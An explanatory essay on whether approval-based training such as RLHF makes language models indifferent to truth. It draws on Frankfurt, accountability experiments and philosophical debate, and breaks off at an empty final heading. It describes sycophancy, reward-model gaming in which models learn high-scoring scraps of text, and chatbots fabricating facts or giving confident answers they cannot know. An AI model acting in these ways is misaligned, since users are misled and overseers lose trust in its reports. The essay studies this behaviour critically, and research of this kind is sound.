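# When approval-seeking training produces indifference to truth in language models

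## What is bullshit, and what is approval training?

Bullshit, as a technical term in philosophy, is speech that someone produces without regard for whether it is true. Harry Frankfurt gave the word this meaning in *On Bullshit* (2005). In this sense, it describes how speech comes about and need not be an insult. Approval training is any method that rewards a language model for answers that people, or other models acting on their behalf, rate highly. Its standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous when OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Developers of the leading chatbots have relied on some version of it ever since.

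People bullshit more readily when they know little about a topic but feel they ought to have an opinion, or when they expect nobody to check. A model in approval training has to produce an answer that pleases a judge, who often can't check it. The training may therefore recreate the conditions that lead people to bullshit, and so cause the model to do the same. Testing this hypothesis requires fairly exact definitions of both bullshit and approval training.

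### Lying and bullshitting

Frankfurt starts from the ordinary thought that bullshit falls short of lying, and asks how the two differ. One of his examples is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about a blessed country whose founders acted under divine guidance. The orator wants the audience to think they have heard a patriot, and doesn't much care what they conclude about the founders. This isn't lying, because a liar would want the audience to believe something the liar takes to be false.

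A liar has to keep track of the truth. Someone who lies about how much money is in their pocket needs a belief about how much is there, and the lie has to fit whatever else the listener knows. A bullshitter has neither constraint, and will make up the surrounding context too if necessary. Frankfurt draws the contrast most sharply in terms of reasons. For most people, the falsity of a statement is a reason against making it, though often a weak one. For the rare person who loves deception it is a reason in favour, while a bullshitter doesn't treat it as a reason either way.

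Indifference to truth can be tested, at least in principle, by changing what a speaker believes and seeing whether their claims change too. An honest speaker's claims will change to match the new belief, and a liar's will change to contradict it. If the speaker is indifferent to truth, their claims will hardly change.

It follows that bullshit can be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy but is still wrong because of how it was made. It also follows that bullshit differs from carelessness. Frankfurt retells an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose friend Fania Pascal, miserable after having her tonsils out, told him she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein replied, disgusted, that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt admits that this reaction is absurd, but the complaint makes sense if Wittgenstein thought Pascal wasn't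 trying to describe her feelings accurately, rather than trying and making a mistake.

For Frankfurt, bullshit also requires pretence. In a bull session, friends try out opinions on religion or sex without anyone assuming that they mean them. Their talk isn't guided by concern for the truth either, but it isn't bullshit because nobody passes it off as sincere. Bullshitters present their talk as a sincere report, and so deceive people about what they are doing. Whether a machine can pretend, or be indifferent to anything, is a separate dispute.

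Frankfurt also thought bullshit was a greater enemy of the truth than lying, partly because bullshitting may weaken a person's habit of attending to how things are. He offers no evidence for this, but the idea may be relevant to systems whose habits come from repeated reward.

### One question, several kinds of answer

Suppose a tourist asks a guide when a bridge went up, and the right answer is 1874.

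| Kind of answer | What the guide believes | What the guide says | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 1874 | "1874." | The belief |
| Honest error | 1847, after misreading the plaque | "1847." | The belief, which is wrong |
| Lie | 1874 | "1674", to make the tour seem worth the money | The belief, which the guide is hiding |
| Bullshit | Nothing in particular | "1874, when this whole valley was booming." | The wish to seem well informed |
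| Sycophancy | 1874 | "Medieval, yes, well spotted", to a tourist who has just guessed so | The tourist's opinion |

The bullshitting guide happens to be right about the date, and that doesn't help.

The table omits hallucination because the term classifies answers on a different basis. A hallucination is a confident statement from a language model that is false or has no support, however it came about. Suppose a chatbot gets the same question and hallucinates that the engineer Thomas Hale, who never existed, finished the bridge in 1861. The answer looks like honest error if the model's training data were wrong and it internally represents 1861 as the date, but like bullshit if its probabilities are spread thinly over a dozen decades and it states 1861 flatly anyway.

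Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *Machine Bullshit*. They compare what a model claims with what it believes, where "belief" means only the probability the model assigns to a statement being true and implies nothing about consciousness. Their Bullshit Index measures how weakly the model's claims and beliefs are related.

Sycophancy is harder to classify. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it as a tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied position even when that conflicts with accuracy or sound judgement. The definition excludes mistakes the model would make without any hint of what the user thinks. On a single occasion, the guide who knows the date and says "medieval" looks like a liar. But over a day, the same guide agrees with a tourist who says Roman and another who says Victorian, regardless of what the guide believes.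 So it seems reasonable that Liang and colleagues count sycophancy as a form of bullshit, even though some sycophantic answers, taken alone, would look like lies.

Their list also includes paltering, which is misleading someone with statements that are literally true, as when an adviser praises a fund's past returns and leaves out the risks. Paltering fits Frankfurt's definition less well. To choose truths that will mislead, a palterer needs a fairly good grasp of the truth being left out, and in that respect is closer to the liar.

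Single answers are therefore poor evidence of indifference. One has to look at many answers, and at what the speaker believed each time.

### How approval training works

A language model is initially trained to predict text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and fragments of web pages. Developers first train such a model on sample exchanges so that it answers questions and stops. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), whose training recipe later developers followed, used about 10,000 examples for this step.

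In the approval stage that follows, the model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a judge picks the better one. A large part of the method's appeal is that comparing answers is much easier than writing a good one. The judge can be a person or a model. Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs a dollar or more, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while model judgements are consistent but systematically biased.

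Judges can't read every answer that training will generate, so developers fit a reward model, a second model that learns from the comparisons to predict which answer a judge would prefer. It gives each answer a score, r. The usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance that A beats B a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1) of the difference in reward:

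P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that the judge will choose either one. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the judge's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the reward model scored that choice two points above the other answer, and 2.13 if two points below.

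This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so there is no level of reward above which an answer counts as true. The reward model is also fitted only to the judges' choices. If 73% of judges prefer a confident wrong date for the bridge to "I don't know", the best-fitting model will score the wrong date one point higher, because that score difference correctly predicts their choices.

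In the last step the model answers a fresh batch of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. What the algorithm tries to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from those it started with, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. Lambert describes what happens when developers push too hard against it: the score keeps climbing while the real quality of the answers peaks and then falls. Some models have learned to repeat rare scraps of text that happened to score well.

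In theory this problem has an exact solution, which Shapira and colleagues use as the basis of their analysis. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows how training can amplify a small preference. Suppose the starting model favoured "I don't know" over the wrong date by 60 to 40. In the made-up example above, three in four judges mildly preferred a definite answer, giving the wrong date a one-point lead. With β at 0.5, that lead changes the split to 83 to 17 in favour of the wrong date.

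One variant, direct preference optimization, drops the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. The training signal still comes from the judges' choices.

### Rewards from a checker

A program can score some answers without a judge. If the task is to add up the prime numbers below 20, the program can extract the final figure, compare it with 77, and give a reward of 1 or 0. For a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, it can run the code on known cases. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A lucky guess still earns the full reward, but guessing won't work consistently over thousands of problems, so the reward favours whatever produces right answers. Lambert contrasts this with a request to explain opportunity cost, where someone has to weigh clarity, completeness and helpfulness along with accuracy.

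A common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to one prompt and scores each by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. If the answers are all right or all wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

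GRPO can use rewards from either a judge or a checker, so using it doesn't by itself train a model toward the truth. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) warns against treating preference data as a record of correctness, because they record which of two answers someone liked better.

Most current models are trained with both kinds of reward. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, was trained on about a million preference pairs and then on some 10,000 checkable prompts. DeepSeek R1's training centred on large-scale reinforcement learning with checkable problems, and added preference rewards at the end. Approval is therefore one of several influences on a finished chatbot, and observing the chatbot isn't enough to show that approval training caused a bad habit.

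Developers have also tried to extend checking to open-ended questions with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model applies to an answer. Lambert reproduces a ten-item rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit on ancient mysteries. Conveying a sense of intrigue is a "hard rule". Accuracy appears only in an item about communicating clearly, which has the lower rank of "principle", and no item covers whether the artifacts exist.

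A judge might well look that up anyway, and mark down an answer that invented them. But the example shows that truth affects a reward for approval when a judge notices that a claim is false and cares that it is. Shapira and colleagues make a similar point about bias. A checker that rewards agreement over correctness is badly specified, whereas a reward model that does so may just reflect what its raters like.

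A model trained for approval resembles Frankfurt's bullshitter, who attends to the facts only so far as they bear on getting away with what he says. Frankfurt's classic cases included advertising and political copy that specialists had tuned with market research and opinion polls, much as models are trained on preferences. This resemblance doesn't establish that approval training makes models indifferent to truth. Judges do catch errors and generally dislike them, so for a model that represents the facts well, telling the truth may often be the easiest way to get a good rating. But a reward for approval favors truth only as far as judges detect and value it. The open questions are how far they do, and what a model learns to do where they don't.

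## What makes people bullshit?

Psychologists have studied lying for decades, but hardly anyone had run an experiment on bullshitting until 2018, when John Petrocelli, a social psychologist at Wake Forest University, published *Antecedents of Bullshitting*. He ran two experiments, using a version of Frankfurt's definition that covers a lack of concern for evidence and established knowledge as well as for truth.

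### Why did Jim drop out?

For the first experiment, Petrocelli recruited 594 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read about a man called Jim who was running for city council. Jim was ahead in some polls but pulled out a month before the election. Petrocelli asked participants to list five reasons why Jim might have done so, and let them believe the study was about how people explain each other's behaviour.

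Petrocelli varied what participants knew, whether they had to answer, and who would be judging them. Half the participants had already read 13 facts about Jim from a personality test, such as that he liked to be admired. Petrocelli told half of all participants that they didn't have to give reasons if they didn't want to. He also told half that the people scoring their answers knew Jim extremely well.

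Afterwards the participants reviewed their reasons and rated how much they had been concerned with genuine evidence and established knowledge. A low rating counted as bullshitting. Petrocelli never used the word with them because, as he explained in a passage that Poynter (2018) quotes, people disagree about what bullshit is and few are ready to admit to it.

Jarrett's *The results are in from the first study* (2018) reports that all three changes made a difference. Participants admitted to more bullshitting when they knew nothing about Jim, when nobody had excused them from answering, and when they had no reason to think the scorers knew him. The effects of obligation and audience also depended on each other. Schley's *What Makes Us Okay With Bullshitting?* (2018) reports that people who felt they had to answer were likely to bullshit even if they thought the scorers knew Jim well, but a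 knowledgeable audience deterred people who were free to skip the question.

Feeling obligated to provide an opinion most likely increased bullshitting in Petrocelli's experiment, although the paper's abstract links bullshitting to a weak expectation of having an opinion. The abstract is probably badly worded, because Petrocelli writes the opposite in his discussion of the results. He concludes that when people don't think they can easily get away with bullshitting, they do it "only when they feel obligated to provide an opinion", and he calls obligation the more potent of the two influences. Other psychologists, including Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang (2020) in *The Bullshitting Frequency Scale*, also read the experiment this way.

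Petrocelli pressured people to answer just by leaving out the sentence that said they didn't have to. An ordinary request for five reasons was apparently enough to get them to make up reasons, even for judges who would know better. Warning people that their answers will be checked may therefore do little good if they still have to say something.

The finding about knowledge is less impressive than it looks. Someone who has read nothing about Jim has no evidence to be concerned with, so a low rating is almost inevitable. The task also invited guesses. A participant who writes that Jim might have fallen ill isn't claiming to know that he did, so by Frankfurt's standard the answer is closer to a bull session than to bullshit. This objection has less force against the other two findings. Telling participants that the scorers know Jim gives them no more facts about him, so if their ratings change,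 they must have changed how they approached the task or how they wished to describe it.

### A professor who agrees

In the second experiment, Petrocelli asked people to justify their views on affirmative action, nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Poynter describes the sample as 234 undergraduate psychology students, while Jarrett calls them online participants. Both descriptions may be right if the students filled in the questionnaire online.

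Petrocelli told a control group to answer with complete candour and did not mention an audience. The other three groups expected a sociology professor with expertise in these issues to read what they wrote. Petrocelli told one of these groups that the professor agreed with their positions, told another that the professor disagreed, and did not tell the third what the professor thought.

Students admitted to the most bullshitting when they had no professor or when the professor agreed with them. They admitted to the least when the professor disagreed, and Schley reports that hiding the professor's views also discouraged bullshitting. The professor was equally expert in all three groups that had one, so expertise can't explain the difference between them. The difference seems to have depended on whether students expected to be challenged.

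The main weakness of both experiments is that they relied on self-report. Petrocelli asked people how much they had cared about evidence, and someone who hadn't cared may not have noticed. The conditions could also have affected the ratings directly. A student who expects a hostile professor has a motive to look careful, and might give the same paragraph a higher rating. Jarrett regrets that nobody else assessed the answers, and the experiments would be much more convincing if independent readers had checked the claims.

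The stakes were also low. The students never had to face the professor, and people giving an opinion about Jim on a survey site lost nothing if they were wrong. Even if the results hold up in ordinary life, Petrocelli warns that calling people out "may not necessarily enhance evidence-based communication" and may just end the conversation, since people can stop bullshitting by going quiet instead of looking things up.

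### Accountability on its own

In 2020, Petrocelli, Watson and Hirt proposed that sticking to the evidence takes more effort than bullshitting, so even people who expect to answer for their claims might bullshit when they have little self-control left. In two experiments, with 210 and 214 participants, people refrained from bullshitting only if they expected to be accountable and also had enough of what the researchers call self-regulatory resources. People who were short of these resources were also more receptive to bullshit and worse at detecting it, so tiredness may be as much of a problem for people judging claims as for people making them.

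The theory behind these experiments is that self-control is a limited supply that runs down with use, but psychologists dispute it. *Beyond Limited Resources* reviews findings that are hard to reconcile with the theory and considers an alternative in which people's priorities and motivation shift over time. The alternative might also explain the experiments' results, since a person who no longer feels like making an effort has much the same reason to bullshit as one who can't. But if the alternative is right, it is misleading to say that people need a mental resource for accountability to work.

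A later experiment found that accountability doesn't always reduce bullshitting. In *The Roles of Expert Power and Legitimate Power in Bullshitting Behavior*, Connolly (2022) made some of 208 Wake Forest students feel accountable. Some students were also given either expert power, which comes from knowing more than others, or legitimate power, which comes from holding a position of authority. Accountability reduced bullshitting among students with neither kind of power, made no difference among those with expert power, and increased it among those with legitimate power.

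Connolly had expected a different result. In an earlier study with Petrocelli, accountability had reduced bullshitting only among people with high power, which is nearly the reverse. One could invent an explanation for both results, perhaps that officeholders feel they must always have an answer, but with groups this small the difference may be noise. Petrocelli also chaired Connolly's thesis committee, so these studies come from one circle of researchers, and they all rely on self-ratings. It's reasonable to believe that accountability often discourages bullshitting, but not that it always does.

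### Frequent bullshitters

Some people bullshit more than others in the same situation. Littrell and colleagues developed the Bullshitting Frequency Scale, a questionnaire that asks people how often they do it in everyday life, again without using the word "bullshit". The answers fell into two groups. Persuasive bullshitting is meant to impress, often by making the speaker seem to know more than they do. Evasive bullshitting avoids a direct answer that might embarrass the speaker or hurt someone, as when a politician talks around a question.

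Among 361 online participants, those who reported more bullshitting described themselves as less honest (r = −0.48) and less sincere (r = −0.62). In a second study of 317 people, bullshitting correlated with everyday lying (r = 0.65). The same people often do both, even though Frankfurt's liar and bullshitter treat the truth in opposite ways.

Bullshitting and lying aren't identical, though. Questions about bullshitting and lying formed separate clusters, and finding lies acceptable was more closely related to a tendency to lie (0.54) than to a tendency to bullshit (0.40). Littrell and colleagues take this as support for Frankfurt's view that bullshit stops just short of lying.

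It's less clear that the scale measures indifference to truth. One original item was about doing these things "regardless of whether I actually know what I'm talking about", which is very close to Frankfurt's definition. The researchers dropped it because the answers were too lopsided for their statistical analysis. The remaining items are mostly about why people bullshit, such as to impress others or get out of answering a question. A person could have these motives and still keep close track of the facts.

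The scale also allows a rough test of whether people's reports about their own bullshitting match what they do. Participants saw a list of topics, some of which didn't exist, and said which ones they were familiar with. People who reported bullshitting more often claimed to know more of the fake topics, with a correlation of 0.26. In a third study, participants could either take a position on a political proposition and write down their reasons, or say that they didn't know enough. Some of the propositions were fake. People who scored high on persuasive bullshitting again overclaimed more, but the correlation was only 0.15. Self-reports therefore seem to match behavior, but only weakly. That is mildly reassuring about Petrocelli's experiments, though participants there rated five reasons they had just written rather than their general habits.

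### Answering to an audience

Researchers have studied accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's claims to someone, for much longer than bullshitting. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. These experiments concern accountability's effects on behaviour generally, so they can't replace direct evidence about bullshitting. But they help to explain why expecting to be checked sometimes makes people more careful and sometimes makes them say what the audience wants to hear.

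Petrocelli's experiment with the professor closely resembles a much older one. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their thoughts on affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. They also had them rate each policy on scales such as foolish to wise. One group believed their answers were anonymous and would go to researchers at another institution. The others expected to explain their opinions on tape to another participant. They either knew nothing about this person's views or learned that those views were consistently liberal or conservative.

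The order of the tasks also mattered. Half the participants spent five minutes writing down their thoughts before rating the policies. The other half rated the policies first, so they had already taken a position when they started writing.

Two trained readers scored the written thoughts for complexity, from 1 to 7. An answer that only called capital punishment barbaric got a 1, while an answer that weighed disgust at the worst crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person got a 3. The policy ratings also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more liberal views.

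| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Liberal views, thoughts first | Liberal views, position first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Accountability had the hoped-for effect in only one of these groups. People who wrote first and didn't know their audience's views produced the most complex thoughts. Apparently, because they had no position they could safely adopt, they tried to anticipate objections, which Tetlock and colleagues call preemptive self-criticism.

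People who wrote first and knew the audience's views shifted towards those views. Their policy ratings were more liberal than the anonymous group's when they expected a liberal, and more conservative when they expected a conservative.

Once people had taken a position, accountability made them think more simply and come up with reasons why they had been right all along, which the researchers call defensive bolstering. Taking a position anonymously didn't have this effect. Tetlock and colleagues also cite a study by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers put the most money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. Facing a hostile audience can evidently worsen people's judgement if they have already committed themselves.

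Conformity disappeared among those who rated the policies first. This surprised the researchers, who had thought of it as a lazy shortcut that people would take with or without time to think. People seem to have needed the five minutes to think their way into the other person's point of view. When the researchers adjusted for the thoughts each person had listed, the shift towards the audience got smaller but didn't vanish. So some people may have persuaded themselves, while others perhaps changed only what they said. Tetlock, interviewed in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), describes "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience and snap back as soon as it has gone.

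These effects are fairly modest. Even the highest-scoring group averaged only 2.05 for complexity, well short of an answer that clearly recognises two sides. A complex answer also isn't necessarily accurate, and opinions on capital punishment can't be scored for accuracy. In an earlier experiment, however, Tetlock and Kim had people make checkable predictions about others' personalities, and found that accountability made them less overconfident.

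This seems to conflict with Petrocelli's results. In his experiment, students bullshitted least when the reader disagreed with them, whereas here people conformed to an audience whose views they knew. But Petrocelli measured how much students thought they had cared about evidence, not which positions they took. A student could search hard for evidence and still adjust the conclusion to suit the professor. The agreeing professor was also a special case, because the professor shared whatever view the student already held. The student had no reason to change that view and could simply stop defending it. A judge's known views can therefore do damage either by making support seem unnecessary or by showing the speaker which answer to support.

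### When accountability helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, asking when accountability weakens people's biases, when it has no effect, and when it strengthens them. Tetlock told Beck that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" of accountability make people more self-critical, and that most forms don't improve judgement at all.

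Accountability helps when people face it before they have committed themselves and don't know the audience's views. They also have to respect the audience. If they think it has no right to influence them, they may assert their views even more strongly or lose interest in the task. Beck, drawing on the review, adds that people should believe their audience is well informed and interested in accuracy.

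Real audiences seldom meet all these conditions. Politicians hire pollsters to find out what voters think, so they know their audience's views. Tetlock himself warns of a big gap between the laboratory and the world, where speakers also try to change the audience judging them.

Some evidence comes from advertising, a business that Frankfurt singled out. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting about advertising copy, with staff from the account, research and creative departments of several agencies. Accountability didn't always lead participants to emphasise the most accurate information, since they weren't always accountable for accuracy. It could also push them towards information that was acceptable to the people they felt they had to answer to, who differed between departments. The meeting was simulated, but the participants were professionals doing something close to their normal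 jobs.

### Judging the result or the method

An organisation can hold people to account for whether they turn out to be right (outcome accountability) or for how they reach their conclusions (process accountability). Many researchers have preferred process accountability, because pressure to get results can make people anxious and defensive, and because a sound judgement can still turn out wrong through bad luck.

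Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested this preference in a ten-month forecasting tournament. The 1,850 participants could give probabilities for up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, their process, or an equal mixture of the two.

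They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a forecaster gives each outcome and what happened, counted as 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. On questions with two outcomes, always answering 50% gives a score of 0.5.

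The Brier score discourages bullshit because forecasters do best on average by reporting what they actually believe. Suppose someone thinks an event is 70% likely. Their expected score, where lower is better, is 0.42 if they report 70%, 0.50 if they report 50%, and 0.60 if they report 100%.

Half of the process score came from signs of diligence that had correlated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as how many links forecasters included in their explanations and how often they updated their forecasts. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the explanations were and how well they applied the training. People in the process group could raise their scores by writing explanations that the raters found useful, whether or not their forecasts came true.

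After the researchers pooled each group's predictions, the outcome group had an average Brier score of 0.28, against 0.30 for the mixed group and 0.33 for the process group. The gap between the outcome and process groups was small but statistically reliable, about 0.23 standard deviations, and it grew over time. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who were accountable only for results were freer to experiment and drop methods that weren't working.

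Forecasters under process accountability, who had to justify their thinking, shared knowledge more effectively, and others who read their explanations made better forecasts. For an organisation that wants to learn as well as be right, this could be worth a slight loss of accuracy.

Chang and colleagues also compared outcome accountability with no accountability and found a larger difference, 0.28 against 0.41. This comparison is weaker because, by their own account, the control group wasn't properly random, and its members got no training and no feedback on their forecasts. The lack of training probably doesn't explain the gap, because untrained forecasters who were accountable for outcomes did just as well as trained ones. But the lack of feedback might, since people who never learn how they are doing have little chance to improve.

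Outcome accountability also needs someone to establish the outcome, and people can learn to manipulate that outcome. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, give the example of managers at the food company Heinz, who got a bonus only if earnings rose each year. The managers produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying early for services, at a cost to the company. Tetlock and Mellers were writing about intelligence analysts, who might similarly improve their accuracy by taking on easier questions.

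An agency that judges analysts by their process risks encouraging them to put their energy into looking rigorous. Judging them by whether policymakers are satisfied may encourage them to support a politician's mistaken view of the world.

Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without reducing the total. Suppose an analyst has to say which countries are secretly building nuclear weapons, and gets into trouble only for missing one. The safest course is to accuse more countries. The analyst will then miss fewer weapons programmes and raise more false alarms, but won't be any better at telling which countries have a programme. Similarly, a check that penalises silence more than error would probably lead people to answer more often without knowing more.

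### Four conditions

Taken together, the experiments suggest that people are more likely to bullshit when:

1. They know little about the subject. A model would then be most at risk on questions where its own beliefs are weak.
2. They feel obliged to answer, as a model might learn to do if its training rewarded a guess more than "I don't know".
3. They don't expect anyone to check, which for a model would mean training on answers that its judges can't verify.
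4. They expect the judge to agree with them, or know what the judge wants to hear, as a model often could from the way a user asks the question.

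## Can a language model be indifferent to truth?

A language model presumably can't be indifferent to truth in the way a bored student is, but philosophers disagree about whether it can be indifferent in some other way. On some of their views, an experiment could test whether approval training makes a model more indifferent to truth, while on others the answer doesn't depend on experimental results.

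### Soft and hard bullshit

The current debate took off in 2024, when the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's false statements are bullshit rather than lies or hallucinations. They distinguished soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to whether a statement is true, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. Hard bullshit involves roughly the pretence that Frankfurt had in mind.

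"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, they presumably reflect its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing text rather than accurate text. The paper is more tentative about hard bullshit, which depends on whether a program whose function is to imitate a human speaker thereby intends to pass itself off as one.

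In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, three philosophers accept that, on their view, ChatGPT is bullshitting even when what it says is true. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, reaches the same conclusion from the mechanics of next-word prediction. Landes argues that a model that names the capital of Canada has only predicted which words are likely to come next, so there is "nothing there to do the caring" whether or not the answer is right.

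Both halves of the argument have problems. The first treats having no attitude to truth as a kind of indifference, but stones on a beach have no attitude to truth either. Fisher (2024) points out that if the stones happened to spell "hi", nobody would think they had greeted anyone, let alone bullshitted.

The second half of the argument is too quick to infer how a system works from what it was built to do. Evolution selected people for reproducing, not for accuracy, yet people often care about the truth. Similarly, training a model to predict text may give it internal states that track facts, because facts help to predict what people write. Whether those states affect its answers depends on the model.

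Even if the argument works, it can't show that approval training does any damage. It applies to every sentence from every language model, so it gives no reason to expect one way of training to produce more indifference than another.

### Blaming the designers or the reward

Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu, in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* (2023), argue that an algorithm bullshits when its creators design it to impress or persuade users without taking care that its output is true. This definition depends on the creators' aims, so it avoids the question of whether models have intentions. On this account, ChatGPT is working as designed if it claims that Mars has 2.5 billion inhabitants. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, calls such systems "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy".

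This is a sensible way to assign blame, but designers' intentions are a poor guide to what a model has learned. A company might want accurate answers and pay judges to look for them, yet still train a model to sound accurate on topics the judges don't understand.

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that the indifference lies in the reward instead. On this view, an assertion is bullshit when its confidence depends on the impression it makes rather than on the evidence behind it. This doesn't require a speaker with a mind, and DeVilling calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter". In one example, a chatbot without access to a clock says that it is 3:47 PM in Tokyo. When the user objects, it admits that it can't know the time.

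DeVilling also explains why well-calibrated internal probabilities aren't enough. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if it states all 50 answers flatly, users can't tell from its wording that they should doubt any of them.

*The Polite Liar* is a conceptual paper with no new data, and it overstates its main claim. DeVilling describes approval training as a reward landscape "where truth carries no gradient", meaning that a truer answer gets no extra reward. That can't be right in general, since judges notice some errors and rate those answers lower. The chatbot's answer about Tokyo also doesn't show where the habit came from. People who answer such questions online usually have a clock, so a model could have learned the form of the answer by imitating them.

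Still, developers can change the reward and see whether the model's answers change with it. This makes DeVilling's explanation much easier to test than one based on the nature of language models or the motives of their makers.

### Does bullshit need a speaker?

Some critics object that only someone who asserts things can bullshit. The most extreme form of this objection implies that chatbots don't even produce meaningful sentences. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. It still allows that people can use the outputs to acquire true beliefs and knowledge.

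*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz 2025) discusses a more moderate position, that chatbots make "quasi-assertions". On this view, readers can treat a chatbot's output as testimony and learn about the world from it without believing that anyone is testifying. Similarly, a friend who tells you to look above Orion's belt can use the fiction to help you find the right stars without believing there is a hunter in the sky.

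The same pretence doesn't work for apologies. When a user told Microsoft's Copilot that one of its answers had cost them $130, it replied that it was really sorry and that their trust mattered to it. The user learns nothing about the world beyond the chatbot by pretending that this is a real apology, since an apology is supposed to reveal something about whoever makes it, including a commitment to do better. Magnus and colleagues think that chatbots lack the first-person attitudes and moral agency needed to apologize.

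If they are right, a chatbot can't be accountable the way a person is. It can apologise fluently without taking responsibility for anything. But this doesn't rule out measuring its indifference to truth. A quasi-assertion still has content, such as that a phone has a certain feature or that a bridge was built in a certain year, and researchers can compare that content with the model's own estimate.

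Fisher proposes a definition of bullshitting that doesn't require a mind. "Mindless bullshitting" means giving a factual answer to a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. Fisher knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992 from which Major emerged soaked and smiling. A month later, its answer to the same question was that no such incident was on record.

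Fisher suspected that ChatGPT had started checking its answers, although other users could still get it to make up the story. A model that checks its answers against outside sources wouldn't be bullshitting by this definition, even if the sources were bad. So Fisher concludes that language models can bullshit but don't have to.

This improves on the view that they always do. But what a model does with the result of a check also matters. If it looks up a date, finds that the user is wrong and agrees anyway, it has checked the answer but ignored the result. Fisher's definition, read literally, does not count that model as indifferent to truth.

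### Judging the answer instead

In 2025, David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan replied to Hicks and his co-authors by proposing to judge what models produce rather than how they produce it. Wyatt sets out their reasons in *Output first*. Models tuned for correctness seem to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. A human bullshitter could care about truth but doesn't, whereas it's very contentious whether a model could care at all. Finally, only some of what models produce is bullshit, and a good account should distinguish it from the rest.

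Wyatt adds his own definition, under which an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. A list of five philosophy articles that don't exist would be bullshit by this definition, but a chatbot's report on a draft paper wouldn't be if it found real flaws the author had missed.

The definition is useful for deciding whether to rely on an answer, but less useful for working out what training has done, because it groups honest errors with fabrications. Better sources would prevent many honest errors, but they may not help if a model invents dates because judges like definite answers. Wyatt accepts that there are separate questions about causes, and those are the ones that matter for training.

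Other critics think the vocabulary is a mistake. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" as metaphors that don't help anyone understand why chatbots get facts wrong. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that calling ChatGPT's output bullshit undermines efforts in education to reduce the harm from these tools. They may be right about the word, but researchers can drop it and still ask how strongly a model's claims depend on its beliefs.

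### Indifference that training adds

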